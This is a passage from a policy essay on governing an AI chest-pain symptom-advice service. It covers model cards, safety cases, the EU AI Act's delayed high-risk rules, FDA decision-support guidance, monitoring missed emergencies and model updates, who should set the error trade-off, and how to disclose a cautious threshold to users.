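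A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format and came closest to asking developers to report which way a model errs. It suggested that they report false-positive and false-negative rates, break results down by group, and state any decision threshold and the reason for it. But the format is voluntary, and the developer of a language model can't report a threshold that another company later chose for its own product. The company behind the symptom-advice service should write a card for the service and link to the model's card.

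A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases come from industries such as railways and nuclear power, and England's health service has long required makers of health software to write them. The company could claim that its service is acceptably safe for adults with chest pain, and support this with evidence that it misses fewer than 6% of emergencies. But the company chooses the claim, and a reader who takes "safe" to mean "few misses" may never ask about needless visits.

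People who have to argue that something is safe may stop looking for danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard. It found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. An entry for dissent in the record gives some protection against this, provided the dissenters can write it themselves.

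### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Software meant to diagnose illness is usually a medical device, and most such devices that use AI will be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. The symptom-advice service could fall into either category, or both. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may fall into neither, because the classification depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

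Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, with tests against measures and probability thresholds the provider has set beforehand. The record's cost ratio and review events would fit into that process. Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. An accuracy figure alone would be misleading here, because the imaginary service gave the right advice to only 42% of callers in its test, while a service that told everyone to wait would have been right for 96%. Article 13's instructions go to organisations that use the system professionally, so the man in bed wouldn't receive them.

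Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. It covers the risk of relying on a system too much, but not the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. It also suits a hospital ward better than a chatbot used at home, where nobody checks the answer before the user reads it. People mostly have to oversee a service like this by reviewing its answers afterwards.

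None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed all three articles, partly because the technical standards companies need to meet the rules were delayed. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A system already on the market before its deadline must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that launches early could therefore go years without having to comply, unless a model update counts as a significant design change.

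The Act's treatment of medical devices is still unsettled. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from the high-risk requirements. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, expected the plan to move those requirements into device law rather than remove them. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states decided against the change in May 2026.

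But on 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that duplicate device law and to have the Commission draft rules for AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states. The committee also wants to exempt some device updates from a complete new assessment. That would spare companies a lot of paperwork over small repairs, but lawmakers would need to keep requiring the assessment for any update that changes whom a service sends to hospital.

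### The American guidance

On 29 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replacing a version that was three weeks old. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the earlier version as promoting innovation in AI, although the document doesn't specifically mention AI.

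Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that the software must support a health professional, and another is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software. A service that advises patients directly can't meet these criteria. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its device rules against such a service, under separate policies for software it considers low-risk.

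Giving the service to nurses instead might not free it from FDA oversight. In one of its examples, the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. But if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it. The service does something similar for the man with chest pain.

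Because the guidance only sorts software into categories, it doesn't require a cost ratio or a statement about the direction of error. On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). That guidance had pointed companies towards reporting both kinds of error by listing sensitivity and specificity among its measures. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a system catches, and specificity is the share of people without an emergency whom it does not flag. FDA reviewers can still ask for both measures when they assess a device.

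### Finding errors after release

Hospitals examine only the people whom the service sends in. From their results, the company could learn that about 6% of those people had acute coronary syndrome, but not how many emergencies the service missed. Official incident reports won't provide the missing data. The AI Act defines a serious incident partly by death or serious harm to someone's health, so a fatal miss may count if someone connects it with the chatbot, but 28,800 wasted nights won't.

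The imaginary service tells about 19,000 users a year to wait, and roughly 60 of them are having an emergency. To find those 60, the company should message everyone it has told to wait, perhaps after an hour and again in the morning. The first message also protects the user, since it can tell him to seek emergency care if the pain has continued. The company should still record such a case as a miss, because the advice to wait delayed his care by an hour.

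People who reply are likely to be healthier than people who don't. Suppose 70% of users reply and 20 of them had an emergency, while another 40 emergencies occurred among the 30% who didn't. If the company assumed the two groups were alike, it would estimate 29 misses a year instead of 60. It could correct this by having nurses trace a random 1,500 of the roughly 5,800 users who didn't reply. The nurses would expect to find about ten emergencies, which scales up to about 40 for the whole group. With users' permission, the company could instead check hospital records and death registers for everyone. It should decide beforehand how long after the advice an emergency still counts as a miss, because a heart attack six weeks later may be a new event.

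Follow-up messages cannot show whether a system's advice led someone to end life support too early, so the record should list the number of such errors as unknown, not zero.

A change in the underlying model can make the original test results invalid. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, so a company that watches only for changes in the published rules may miss a change in the advice. The company can ask the developer for a version of the model that stays the same, but developers eventually retire old versions.

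One simple check is to track the share of users sent to hospital. The imaginary service sends 61%, and with about 960 users a week, chance alone usually moves that figure by no more than 3 points either way, so a shift of more than 5 points deserves investigation. This check would catch a model that had become much more or less cautious overall. But it wouldn't catch a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of emergencies missed, which would lower the share of users sent to hospital by only about a tenth of a point.

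The company should rerun its 300 test emergencies on a schedule, whether or not anyone has announced an update, and compare the answers case by case. If the new version misses 12 emergencies that the old one caught, and catches only two that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about once in 80 times. Some of the cases should be new each time, in case the old ones are now in the model's training data.

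### Who should set the policy

Clinicians know how often mild symptoms turn out to be serious and what happens to people who wait, so they are the right people to choose the test cases and check the estimates. But they have no special authority to decide how many wasted nights are acceptable to save one life. Their work also affects which errors they notice. An emergency doctor sees a crowded waiting room every shift, while a cardiologist remembers the patients who arrived too late.

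Patients bear most of the harm from both errors, so they have the best claim to set the ratio. They may choose a much more cautious one than a hospital would. In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues found that 63% of the women they surveyed would accept 500 or more false positives for each life saved by breast screening. If one missed heart emergency in ten led to a death, 500 needless visits per life saved would equal 50 per missed emergency, the ratio in the imaginary record. But a needless night in hospital differs from a worrying mammogram, and the women were deciding only for themselves. A panel should therefore include people who have waited for hours in a full emergency department and people who lost a relative because nobody sent that relative to one.

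The deploying company has the data and can correct a bad setting within a day. It will also have to answer for the result, so it's fair for it to have some control. The argument against letting it choose is that it has a stake in the answer. Chen and colleagues describe developers' own safeguards as a substitute for formal regulation, since general-purpose models don't face the review that medical products do before release. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a company's private choice works like a public health policy. OpenAI invites public comments on its Model Spec and says it has made many changes because of them, but its own staff approve the final text.

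Regulators can bind every company at once, so a careful service doesn't lose users to a more soothing rival. They also answer, at least indirectly, to elected governments. But they work slowly and have their own reason to prefer caution. A regulator may face a public inquiry if it approves a service that misses a heart attack, but nobody investigates it for thousands of needless visits. A single national ratio would also ignore the difference between a city with six hospitals and a valley with none.

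These arguments support dividing the decision. A regulator should set the permitted range and make companies publish their records. Within that range, a panel with a majority of patients should choose the ratio. Clinicians should be responsible for the estimates and the tests, and the company should carry out the policy and report what happens. The body now called NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, separated values from evidence in this way in 2002. It set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on moral questions, while specialists went on judging the clinical evidence.

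### Telling users that the advice is cautious

If the man knew that the service sends in people with a 2% risk, he might decide that it sends everybody in and go back to sleep. Some designers would keep the policy secret for that reason.

The argument for telling him is stronger. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), proposed testing a deceptive practice by asking whether its defenders could justify it in public to reasonable people. A low threshold passes this test because it still works when everyone knows about it. If the man hears that his risk is 4%, that the service sends people to hospital at 2% or above, and that a missed heart attack is much worse than a wasted night, he still has good reason to go. An inflated estimate fails because it works only while the company hides the inflation.

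The law requires much less than this. Under the AI Act, people generally have a right to know they are talking to an AI system. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 California law that bars developers from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. Neither rule would require anyone to tell the man that someone chose a threshold for him.

The service could state its policy and the reason for it in one sentence: "We advise going to hospital whenever the chance of a heart emergency is about 1 in 50 or more, because missing one is far worse than a wasted trip." This sentence should come after the instruction to call an ambulance, with a link to the full record, where users can see who set the ratio and that an insurer pays for the service. The company should test the sentence before relying on it. If fewer people with real emergencies go to hospital after reading it, the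 company should move it to a message that arrives once the user has called for help.
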